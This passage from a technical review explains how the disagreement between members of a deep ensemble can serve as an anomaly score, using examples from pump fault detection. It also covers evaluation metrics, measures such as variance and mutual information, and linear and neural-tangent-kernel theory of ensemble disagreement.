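# Ensemble disagreement as an anomaly score, from deep ensembles to time series

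## Background: anomaly scores and deep ensembles

Anomaly detection means finding observations that differ from what is normal for a system, such as readings from a failing machine or a photograph of something a classifier never saw in training. One way to do this is ensemble disagreement, which involves training several neural networks on the same data, giving each new observation to all of them, and using the size of their disagreement as a sign of how unusual the observation is. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data, but the method is difficult because they may not reliably disagree on all other inputs.

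*Detection of Anomalies and Faults in Industrial IoT Systems by Data Mining* (2020) describes a water purification plant's pump, which has a pressure sensor at its outlet. Water arrives at varying pressure, and the pump has to deliver it at a nearly constant pressure of about 15 bar. The operators want an alarm that goes off when the pump starts to fail. Training a classifier, the obvious approach, requires recordings of both healthy and failing pumps, and often nobody has recordings of failure. *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) notes that maintenance crews usually repair or replace a pump long before it breaks, so full records of a breakdown are scarce. Even a plant that has a few such records has none for kinds of fault it hasn't had yet.

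So the detector has to learn from normal data alone. In the water plant, a neural network learned to predict the pump's output during normal operation. The residual, which is the gap between the measured and predicted values, then showed how far the pump's behaviour differed from usual. The suggested alarm threshold was a fixed residual of 0.13.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

That gap is an example of an anomaly score, a number that the detector computes for each input and that is higher for inputs it rates as more anomalous. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) treats normal behaviour as a probability distribution and defines anomalies as the points where its density falls below some cut-off, so an ideal score would rise as the density falls. Nobody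 knows this distribution for a real pump, so every practical score is a substitute for the ideal one.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an airplane. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the appearance or conditions change, as when a healthy pump runs at a speed that never occurs in the training log.

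Researchers usually evaluate an anomaly score without choosing a threshold. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold goes from high to low. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada et al., 2026), which covers a competition in detecting faulty machines by their sound, computes it by counting the pairs in which the anomaly scores higher. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous recordings there are 10,000 pairs, and a detector that orders 7,000 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.7. Random scores get 0.5 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified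 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at one fixed threshold, but it has two definitions that measure opposite errors. If anomalies are the positive class, the threshold is set where the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs it also flags, which are false alarms. If normal inputs are the positive class, the threshold is set where 95% of normal inputs pass, and FPR@95 is the share of anomalies that also pass, which are misses. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat normal inputs as positive, while many other papers treat anomalies as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that studies cite one another while switching between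 the two definitions without saying so. For the pump, only the definition with normal inputs as positive gives a threshold that can be set in advance, because setting it takes no examples of failure, although measuring the misses still does.

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how rare anomalies are, and to whoever answers the alarms that rarity matters a lot. Sánchez and colleagues show why, somewhat by accident. They trained autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on about 185,000 healthy samples from a hydraulic pump with 52 sensor channels, one sample a minute. The reconstruction error served as the score, with a threshold at a percentile of the errors on the training data. The detectors caught over 99% of the faulty samples and flagged about 5% of the healthy ones, and about 93% of their alarms were real. But 42% of the test samples were faulty. In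 the full log the share is about 7%, going by the paper's own sample counts, and at the same error rates a bit under 60% of the alarms would be real. (The paper's text puts the share at 1% to 3%, which would be a good deal worse.)

### Four things that a score might find

A high score can mean several different things, and it is easy to test a detector on one of them and then use it for another. For the pump, a score might find:

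- An input unlike the training data. The operators run the pump at a speed that is nowhere in the log.
- A rare but valid input. The log contains two cold starts, and this morning brings a third.
- An input that the model gets wrong. The predicted pressure is off, for whatever reason.
- A fault in the monitored system. A seal is leaking.

The cold start shows how these differ. A perfect OOD detector would not flag it, because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Neither would a perfect fault detector, because nothing is wrong with the pump. But a detector of low-density inputs would flag it, because it is rare. The network has only two earlier examples to learn from and probably predicts the pressure badly, so a detector of prediction errors would flag it too.

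Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier. They then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods find both. They seem right about the methods, but dropping the distinction doesn't help an operator who has to decide whether to send someone to look at the pump.

Results from the machine-sound competition show that new conditions can be mistaken for faults. The organisers supply 990 normal training clips from one operating condition and only 10 from another, where the speed, load or background noise may differ. For one type of machine, a baseline autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.76 when the normal test clips came from the first condition and 0.38 when they came from the second. Because 0.38 is below 0.5, healthy machines in the less familiar condition usually scored higher than broken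 ones.

A classifier can also be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers by using the true labels to reject every OOD image and accept all the rest. In one group of tests, the OOD images all showed new classes, so the classifier was bound to get every one of them wrong. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of these tests, because the classifier also got some familiar images wrong. When a set of photographs was brightened, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all of those photographs as unfamiliar would mostly discard correct predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes the related criticism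 that researchers give catching a classifier's mistakes as their purpose and then test for distribution shift instead.

Later work suggests the gap is more basic. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that being unsure about a label is different from being OOD. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with full confidence, yet be rightly unsure about a familiar kind of photograph that shows both animals. The researchers took images with several valid labels from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested whether a classifier's uncertainty could distinguish them from OOD images. The AUROC was only around 0.6.

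*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives the best possible score for several of these tasks. For OOD detection, it is the input's density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution, which does not depend on the model's predictions. The model's expected loss on an input is the best score for deciding whether it should decline to answer. The paper also ranks fourteen uncertainty methods on each task, and some pairs of methods swap places between the top and bottom of the ranking from one task to another. A good AUROC on an OOD benchmark is therefore fairly weak evidence that a detector will find leaking seals.

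### The deep ensemble recipe

Disagreement needs several networks that could disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which came out in its published form in 2017, gave a widely used recipe for making them. The aim was to get honest confidence estimates out of ordinary networks. The main alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights and is often slower and harder to implement. Each network in the ensemble is a member, and the recipe goes like this:

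1. Use a network that outputs a distribution. A classifier already does so, since it gives a probability for each class. For a quantity such as pressure, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single value.
2. Use a proper scoring rule as the loss. This is a rule whose expected value is best only when the predicted distribution equals the true one, so overconfidence doesn't pay. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers qualifies. For a mean and a variance, the loss on an observed value y is ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ², plus a constant. Predicting a large variance makes a large error cheaper, but the first term charges for it on every example.
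3. Start each member from different random weights, and shuffle the training data differently for each.
4. Give every member the full training set.
5. Train five members by default. They don't interact, so they can train in parallel.
6. Average the predictions. With M members, p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x). For pressure this gives a mixture of five bell curves, which the recipe replaces with one bell curve of the same mean and variance.

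The first step may look fussy. Why not train five networks to output plain values and read the uncertainty off their spread? Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried exactly that on a large regression dataset, and intervals that should have held 80% of the observations held only 20%. The spread of the members leaves out the randomness in the outcome itself, so on its own it can be far too narrow as an error bar. (It might still rank inputs usefully, which is all that an anomaly score needs.)

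An ensemble of five networks is a compromise between accuracy and compute. On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%, so five networks gave most of the improvement.

The third and fourth steps replace bootstrap resampling, the classic way to make ensemble members differ. To build a bootstrap sample from N data points, one draws a point at random N times, putting it back each time, so some points appear repeatedly and others never. The chance that a given point appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for large N. Each member would therefore train on only about 63% of the distinct points, and deep networks generally do better with more data. Resampling makes sense for models that always reach the same solution from the same data, but neural networks can reach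 many. In practice, random starts and shuffling gave enough variety, and resampling made the results worse.

The recipe also included an optional step, adversarial training. For each training input, it adds a copy with the same label, shifted by 1% of the input's range in the direction that most increases the loss. This smooths the predictions around the training points. It helped on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as more networks were added to the ensemble, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not treat it as necessary.

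The main drawback is that five members take five times the training and memory of one. Many approximations now need fewer resources, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still call deep ensembles the gold standard in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

The 2016 recipe was mostly about the averaged prediction, but the use of disagreement itself as a signal is older. In active learning, an algorithm picks which unlabelled inputs a person should label next. One approach from the early 1990s trains a committee of models and requests labels where they disagree most. If two models fit all the existing labels but give different answers for a new input, at least one of them is wrong there, and a new label will show which. An anomaly detector can use the same measure of disagreement to raise an alarm. The inputs most worth labelling are not always the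 ones that should raise an alarm, since a label can be useful for improving predictions on other inputs.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this split depends on the model and its inputs. For example, pressure swings that seem random with one sensor may be predictable with two. All the members of an ensemble learn from the same noisy data, so the hope is that they will agree on how noisy the data are and disagree where the data don't determine the answer. Their disagreement would then measure the epistemic part.

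## How disagreement is measured

A disagreement score reduces the members' predictions for each input to one number. If the members predict a quantity, such as the pump's outlet pressure, this is usually the variance of their predictions. If they predict a class, researchers use several measures, which can rank the same inputs differently.

### When the members predict a quantity

In the deep ensemble recipe, member m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for each input. Let μ̄ be the average of the M means. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the combined prediction a variance equal to the average of σₘ² + μₘ², minus μ̄². The average of μₘ² minus μ̄² is just the variance of the means, so the total splits in two:

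total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term, the average predicted variance, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of the members' means, represents epistemic uncertainty and measures how much the members disagree.

Suppose five members predict a flow of 10.0, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 9.8 litres per second. Their mean is 10.0 and the squared distances from it sum to 0.10, so the variance is 0.02 if we divide by five, or 0.025 if we divide by four. If each member also predicts a variance of 0.09, adding the 0.02 gives a total of 0.11, less than a fifth of which comes from disagreement. A score based on total variance would mostly reflect the predicted noise in the flow.

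The split also depends on how well the members learn to predict variances, which is difficult. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the usual loss shrinks an example's gradient as its predicted variance grows. A network can therefore predict a large variance where it fits badly, and then learn little from those examples. Some of the formula's noise term may come from poor training.

### When the members predict a class

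Now member m outputs a probability pₘ(c) for each class c, and the ensemble's prediction is the average, p̄(c).

In the simplest measure, each ensemble member votes for its most probable class, and the score is the share of members that don't vote for the class with the most votes. Four votes for "cat" and one for "dog" give a score of 0.2. The score doesn't account for confidence, so a vote at 51% counts as much as a vote at 99%.

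The variance of the predicted probabilities takes confidence into account. It is calculated for each class as for a numerical prediction, then summed over the classes: Σ_c (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(c) − p̄(c))².

Mutual information, the most common choice, starts from entropy. The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c). It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The measure is ensemble entropy minus average member entropy:

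mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

If we assume that one member, picked at random, has the right class probabilities, we can interpret mutual information as how much learning which member it is would reduce our uncertainty about the class, on average.

The subtraction separates disagreement between members from uncertainty they share. Suppose an ensemble has ten members and there are two classes. If all ten members output (0.5, 0.5), the ensemble entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so mutual information is 0. If five members output (0.99, 0.01) and the other five (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so the ensemble entropy is still 0.693. But each member's own entropy is now only 0.056, so mutual information is 0.637.

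It isn't obvious that a difference of entropies measures how far apart the members are. It does, because it equals the mean KL divergence from each member to the average. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p(c) log (p(c)/q(c)), which is zero only when the two are the same. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives:

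(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log pₘ(c) − (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log p̄(c)

The first term on the right is minus the average member entropy. In the second, log p̄(c) is the same for every member, so averaging over the members turns pₘ(c) into p̄(c). The second term therefore equals −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c), the ensemble entropy. Together, the two terms give the ensemble entropy minus the average member entropy, which is the mutual information. The equation also shows that mutual information can never be negative.

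The 2017 deep ensembles paper defines "disagreement", in a footnote, as the sum of these divergences rather than their mean. The sum equals M times the mutual information, or 6.37 in the example with ten contradicting members. Both versions rank inputs in the same order, but a threshold chosen for one won't work for the other.

Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017), in *Efficient variational Bayesian neural network ensembles for outlier detection*, used the sum as an outlier score soon afterwards. The networks in their more efficient kind of ensemble disagreed by only 0.001 to 0.01, against 0.1 to 1 for ordinary ensembles. They note that detecting outliers depends on how disagreement on unfamiliar inputs compares with disagreement on familiar ones, so they set the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement on a batch of training data.

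### How noisy five members are

A variance estimated from five members is very rough, because they are a small sample of the networks that different seeds could have produced. If the members' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution across seeds, the relative standard deviation of the sample variance is √(2/(M − 1)), or 71% for five members and 20% for fifty. A five-member estimate will then be less than half the true variance about a quarter of the time.

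This noise limits any detector that uses the score. Suppose every anomaly had exactly twice the true variance of every normal input. An ensemble of unlimited size would separate the two groups perfectly. With five members and independent estimates for each input, an anomaly would score higher than a normal input only 74% of the time (an AUROC of 0.74). Fifty members would raise the AUROC to 0.99. The recipe's default of five may be enough to estimate the average prediction, but estimating the spread takes more members.

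Dividing by M also makes the estimate too low on average, because the formula measures distances from the members' own mean μ̄, which lies closer to them than the true mean μ over all possible seeds. If σ² is the true variance across seeds, the squared distances from μ add up to Mσ² on average. Measuring from μ̄ instead reduces this sum by M(μ̄ − μ)², which is σ² on average. That leaves (M − 1)σ², so dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias. This multiplies the estimate by M/(M − 1), which raises 0.02 to 0.025 in the flow example. The factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't change their order or make the score less noisy. The correction matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes or adding the disagreement to the predicted variance.

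Mutual information is also too low on average in small ensembles, but no fixed factor corrects it, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. They instead use the jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one member at a time. The corrected value is M times the full estimate, minus M − 1 times the average of the leave-one-out estimates. Applied to a variance, the jackknife gives exactly the M/(M − 1) correction.

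The jackknife can be crude with five members. If each member gives all its probability to one of two classes and they split four to one, the correction raises mutual information by 40%, from 0.500 to 0.703. If they split three to two, it raises mutual information by 19%, from 0.673 to 0.802. Both corrected values exceed 0.693, the maximum for two classes. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction may fail for small ensembles whose probabilities are near 0 or 1, although it removed most of the dependence on ensemble size in their image experiments.

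Mutual information can be a coarse score. In the same example, with five fully confident members and two classes, it can take only three values: 0, 0.500 and 0.673. In general, it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With five members and a thousand classes, the limit is 1.61, while ensemble entropy can reach 6.91.

Another limit applies when the members are nearly certain. Suppose four members give "cat" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The average member entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is 0.033. Christensen and colleagues proved that, with two classes, five predictions with the same ensemble entropy can't have more mutual information than this. So when a small ensemble is this confident, the average member entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, has to be larger than the mutual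 information, regardless of where the uncertainty actually comes from.

Disagreement shrinks in bigger networks, and one suggested reason is that these networks tend to be more confident. In experiments, mutual information, which measures disagreement, fell to about 20% of ensemble entropy for the largest networks, and adding members raised its share again.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

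In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information should not be called "epistemic uncertainty", though many papers call it that without comment. They treat the ensemble members as a sample from a belief distribution over the true class probabilities, list properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, and show cases where mutual information lacks them.

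The main example from Wimmer and colleagues has two classes and two beliefs about the probability of the first class. One belief is uniform from 0 to 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing. The other puts half its weight on exactly 0 and half on exactly 1, so it includes the knowledge that one of the classes is certain, but not which one. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for the uniform belief and 1 bit, the maximum, for the two-point belief (a bit is 0.693 nats). Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, starts from a similar intuition that a uniform belief should have very high or maximal epistemic uncertainty.

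The example is a good one, but it counts against much more than mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues also want uncertainty to grow when a belief spreads out while keeping the same mean. Drawing a probability u from the even belief, then replacing u with 1 with probability u and with 0 otherwise, keeps the mean the same, increases the spread, and produces the two-point belief. Any measure that always grows with spread therefore has to rate the two-point belief as more uncertain, so no measure can meet both demands in full. One has to choose between measuring ignorance and measuring spread, and an ensemble score seems to measure spread.

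Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information does not meet the requirement about spread. This appears to be a mistake, since the two beliefs in their example have different means, 0.7 and 0.5. Three of the same researchers, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), later proved in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that mutual information never falls when a belief spreads out around the same mean, so it meets the requirement.

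Another objection is that mutual information changes when a belief moves along the probability scale without changing shape, but Wimmer and colleagues want the measure to stay constant. They report 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect exists but is small in this case.

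*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats all three objections and uses the variance of each class's probability instead, arguing that this avoids them. Variance does stay constant under such a shift, but the objection about ignorance still applies, because variance ranks the even belief (0.083) below the two-point belief (0.25), as mutual information does.

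In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) defend the dependence on location. They show that with a lot of data, mutual information for two classes is roughly the variance of the predicted probability p divided by 2p(1 − p), so the same variance counts for more when p is near 0 or 1. They think this is right because more data could remove the doubt if the true outcome is nearly certain and the predictions still vary, whereas much of the doubt will remain if the outcome is close to a coin toss. The derivation assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities, which they admit can be unrealistic for deep networks.

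The most important objection in practice is probably to the split itself. Average member entropy is meant to estimate noise, but the networks producing the estimate may have learned very little, so it can include ignorance too. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The noise in the photographs doesn't depend on how many of them a network has seen, yet average member entropy started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank images to a few pixels across, accuracy collapsed but mutual information stayed low and almost flat. When they tested networks trained on rectangles with irregular polygons, the deep ensemble's average member entropy rose along with its mutual information, so an unfamiliar input can evidently raise either term.

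A deep ensemble also leaves out part of the epistemic uncertainty. Its members share the same training data, so their spread doesn't measure how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To estimate the missing part, Jain and Bates trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of the training set. On four tasks, covering photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the part due to the data was about 0.2 to 0.5 times the part due to the seeds. The ordinary ensemble's mutual information ranked inputs much as the seed part did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Jain and Bates think this explains why deep ensembles work, since the seeds account for most of the total epistemic uncertainty.

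*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues that mutual information treats the ensemble's average as the correct prediction, which is doubtful with few members. It proposes averaging the KL divergence over all pairs of members instead. The result equals mutual information plus the mean divergence in the reverse direction, from the average to each member.

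The pairwise measure has no upper limit. If the ten contradicting members go from 99% to 99.9% confidence, mutual information rises from 0.637 to 0.685, while the pairwise measure rises from 2.25 to 3.45. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single near-zero probability can dominate the score. They describe a bounded version that compares both members of each pair with their midpoint but is less sensitive. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) sets out a grid of such measures. They differ in whether the prediction comes from one network, the ensemble average or a random member, and in which of these is treated as the truth.

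*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) avoids the dispute by calling mutual information a measure of diversity and leaving out the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric". This seems better for an anomaly score, because the choice of measure can affect which inputs raise an alarm, while its name doesn't.

### Which choices change the ranking

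For a fixed ensemble, some choices change the score's values but not the order of the inputs: summing or averaging the divergences, measuring them in nats or bits, using a variance or its square root, and dividing by M or M − 1.

Two measures of disagreement can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. For example, this can happen when half the members give the first of two classes a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4 on one input, while on a second input half give it 0.99 and the other half 0.89.

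| Measure | Members at 0.6 and 0.4 | Members at 0.99 and 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of differing labels | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Mean pairwise KL divergence (nats) | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| Ensemble entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.227 |

Mutual information and the pairwise measure give the second input a higher anomaly score, even though all the members choose the same label for it. The other measures give the first input a higher score. The rankings differ because of the division by probability that Jain and Bates found. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) derives the same weighting for each class, so a given variance in a class's probability counts fifty times as much when the average probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. Mutual information is therefore more sensitive to small differences over unlikely classes.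 This sensitivity helps if the differences arise because the input is unfamiliar rather than from chance differences between the members.

Hofman and colleagues show that several of these measures belong to one family. Each measures how much lower the expected loss would be if one could predict with the true probabilities instead of the ensemble's average, and they differ in which loss function they use. The logarithmic loss gives mutual information, and the squared loss gives the variance of the probabilities. The zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, gives a confidence-weighted version of label disagreement that is zero whenever all the members choose the same class. They argue that the best choice depends on the task. When a deep ensemble had to distinguish familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar images of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.872 with mutual information, 0.868 with variance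 and 0.776 with the zero-one measure, but the zero-one measure was the best of the three at choosing which images to label next.

Mutual information subtracts average member entropy from ensemble entropy, which also changes how inputs are ranked. Ensemble entropy is at most log C, where C is the number of classes, so mutual information is at most log C minus average member entropy. The score is therefore low when every member's prediction is highly uncertain. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.6 nats, for example, it is at most 0.093 nats. For a high score, as Xia and Bouganis put it, the members have to disagree confidently. If unfamiliar inputs mostly make each network's prediction uncertain, mutual information can rank them below familiar inputs on which a few members confidently disagree.

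In regression, disagreement can similarly be scored by the raw variance of the members' means or by that variance relative to the noise they predict. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains that the variance-based measure roughly matches mutual information when every member predicts a bell curve of about the same width, but that the two can diverge when the widths vary a lot. For the flow sensor, a variance of 0.02 between the means is 22% of a predicted variance of 0.09. At another operating point, the means might have a variance of 0.05 and the members might predict a variance of 1. That point would have a higher raw score than the first but a lower relative score, at 5%.

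## Why members should differ on unfamiliar inputs

Nothing in a disagreement score compares a new input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates ensembles of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, concludes from this that one has to check by experiment whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. There is also an argument for expecting them to, which has four premises:

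1. Training forces the members to agree near the training data.
2. Elsewhere, training leaves their predictions undetermined.
3. Members with different seeds therefore become different functions.
4. Anomalies lie where the predictions are undetermined.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives a recent version of the argument, for an ensemble that detects when a control policy has entered an unfamiliar environment. The training objective keeps the variance of the members' predictions small in familiar environments, but in a very different one the members "will not have converged to a common prediction". The paper allows that members may still agree by coincidence in some regions where they had no training data. A detector will miss any anomaly in these regions, so their size matters a lot. Even an ensemble of linear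 models has regions like this, although its members don't agree there by coincidence.

### A linear model

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out the linear case exactly. Each member predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the entries of the input x, and has more weights than there are training examples. The labels contain no noise. Each member's starting weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation a. Gradient descent in very small steps then reduces its squared training error to zero.

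The gradient of the squared error on one example is a multiple of that example's input. Each training step therefore adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. It can't change the weights in any direction at right angles to all the training inputs, so in those directions each member keeps its random starting weights. This gives a simple formula for the disagreement:

variance at x = a² ‖x⊥‖²

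Here x⊥ is what remains of x after subtracting the linear combination of the training inputs closest to x.

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with label 3. The prediction at this input is the first weight, w₁, so training moves w₁ to 3 in every member and leaves w₂ at its random initial value. A member's prediction at (x₁, x₂) is then 3x₁ + w₂x₂, and the variance across members is a²x₂². At (1, 0.5), which is half a unit from the training input, the variance is 0.25a². At (10, 0), which is nine units away, the variance is zero because every member predicts 30. Any linear model that fits the training example must predict 30 there, so adding more members wouldn't increase the variance. Whether 30 is correct depends on whether the true relation is still linear that far out.

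The formula supports the premise that members agree near the data. The length of x⊥ can't exceed the distance from x to the nearest training input, so the standard deviation across members is at most that distance multiplied by a. An input very close to a training example therefore gets a low score, but an input far from all of them can get one too.

But a new in-distribution input need not be close to any training example. In Young's simulation, the models had 60 weights and 20 training inputs, which left 40 directions free. If normal inputs point in every direction equally often, a new one has on average 40/60 of its squared length outside the span of the training inputs. An OOD input of the same length, equally free to point anywhere, has the same average share outside it, so the score couldn't separate the two. The score works better if normal inputs vary in only a few directions, which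 20 examples can cover. This seems plausible for machines. If a pump's speed and flow always rise and fall together in the training log, a reading that breaks this pattern has a part outside the span.

Young's simulated ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% across starting scales a that varied by a factor of several hundred. Young treats the variance's dependence on a as a serious flaw. If the true weights came from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance would be τ²‖x⊥‖², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (a/τ)², and a is only a training setting. This is a strong objection to using the variance as an error bar, but for an anomaly score it only changes the alarm threshold, because the factor is the same for every input.

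In practice, the freedom is easy to remove. Weight decay, a common training option, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the example, it would gradually pull w₂ to zero in every member, since no training example counteracts it, and the disagreement would disappear everywhere. (Young also proves that disagreement can collapse in a different setting, where the training objective has a single best predictor.) Deep networks have many solutions even with weight decay, so the effect on them needn't be this drastic.

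### Very wide networks

If a neural network is wide enough, its output is nearly linear in its weights, even though it is not linear in its input. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses earlier results on very wide networks to describe what a deep ensemble computes. Each weight in such a network barely changes during training, so the trained output is close to the starting output plus the sum of the weight changes, each multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight. This is again a linear model, with these sensitivities in place of the input's entries.

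The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), is the inner product of the sensitivities at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every seed and stays constant throughout training. With squared error as the loss, a fully trained member is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ qᵢ(x) (yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ))

where f₀ is the member's random starting function and the sum runs over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Training corrects the starting function's error at each example, and the coefficient qᵢ(x) determines how much of that correction reaches x. The coefficients depend only on the kernel and the training inputs: as a row of numbers, they are Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹, where X stands for all the training inputs together. Regrouping the terms gives:

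f(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ(x) yᵢ + [f₀(x) − Σᵢ qᵢ(x) f₀(xᵢ)]

The first sum is the same in every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracket. The sum inside the bracket estimates the starting function at x from its values at the training inputs, and the error in this estimate remains in each member's output. At a training input the estimate is exact, because that input's coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so every member outputs the training label.

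Suppose there is a single training input and the starting functions have a variance of 1 at every input. At a new input where the coefficient is 0.8 and the starting values have a correlation of 0.9 with those at the training input, the variance across trained members is 1 − 2(0.8)(0.9) + 0.8² = 0.20. At an input where the coefficient and the correlation are both zero, training leaves the variance at 1.

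In both the linear and wide-network formulas, the disagreement depends on the positions of the training inputs but not on their labels. This suits a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it means that the score doesn't rise where a function is hard to learn despite plenty of data. What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the kernel, and therefore on the network's design, so it may have little to do with what looks strange to a person.

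He et al. explain why this disagreement isn't a Bayesian uncertainty. It depends on two kernels. One describes how the starting functions' values at different inputs vary together, and the other, the tangent kernel, describes how correcting the prediction at one input changes predictions at others. A Bayesian interpretation requires the two kernels to be equal up to a constant factor. They are in the linear model, which is why its variance was wrong only by a constant, but they aren't in a network that trains all its layers. In the infinite-width limit, the standard ensemble's variance is never larger than that of a modified ensemble that does have a Bayesian interpretation. In a small test with 20 training points in two clusters, the standard ensemble was overconfident outside the training data.

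The formula describes an idealised network. He et al. note that their analysis applies to "lazy" learning, in which the network's internal features hardly change, whereas ordinary networks usually learn new features. The analysis also assumes squared error, but classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy.

### Do different seeds give different functions?

Ordinary networks might still reach the same function from every seed. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested this in *Deep Ensembles* with three image classifiers of different sizes, which had accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% on CIFAR-10. They saved checkpoints, or copies of the network at different stages of one training run, and measured the share of images that each pair of checkpoints labeled differently. They then made the same comparison between finished networks from different seeds.

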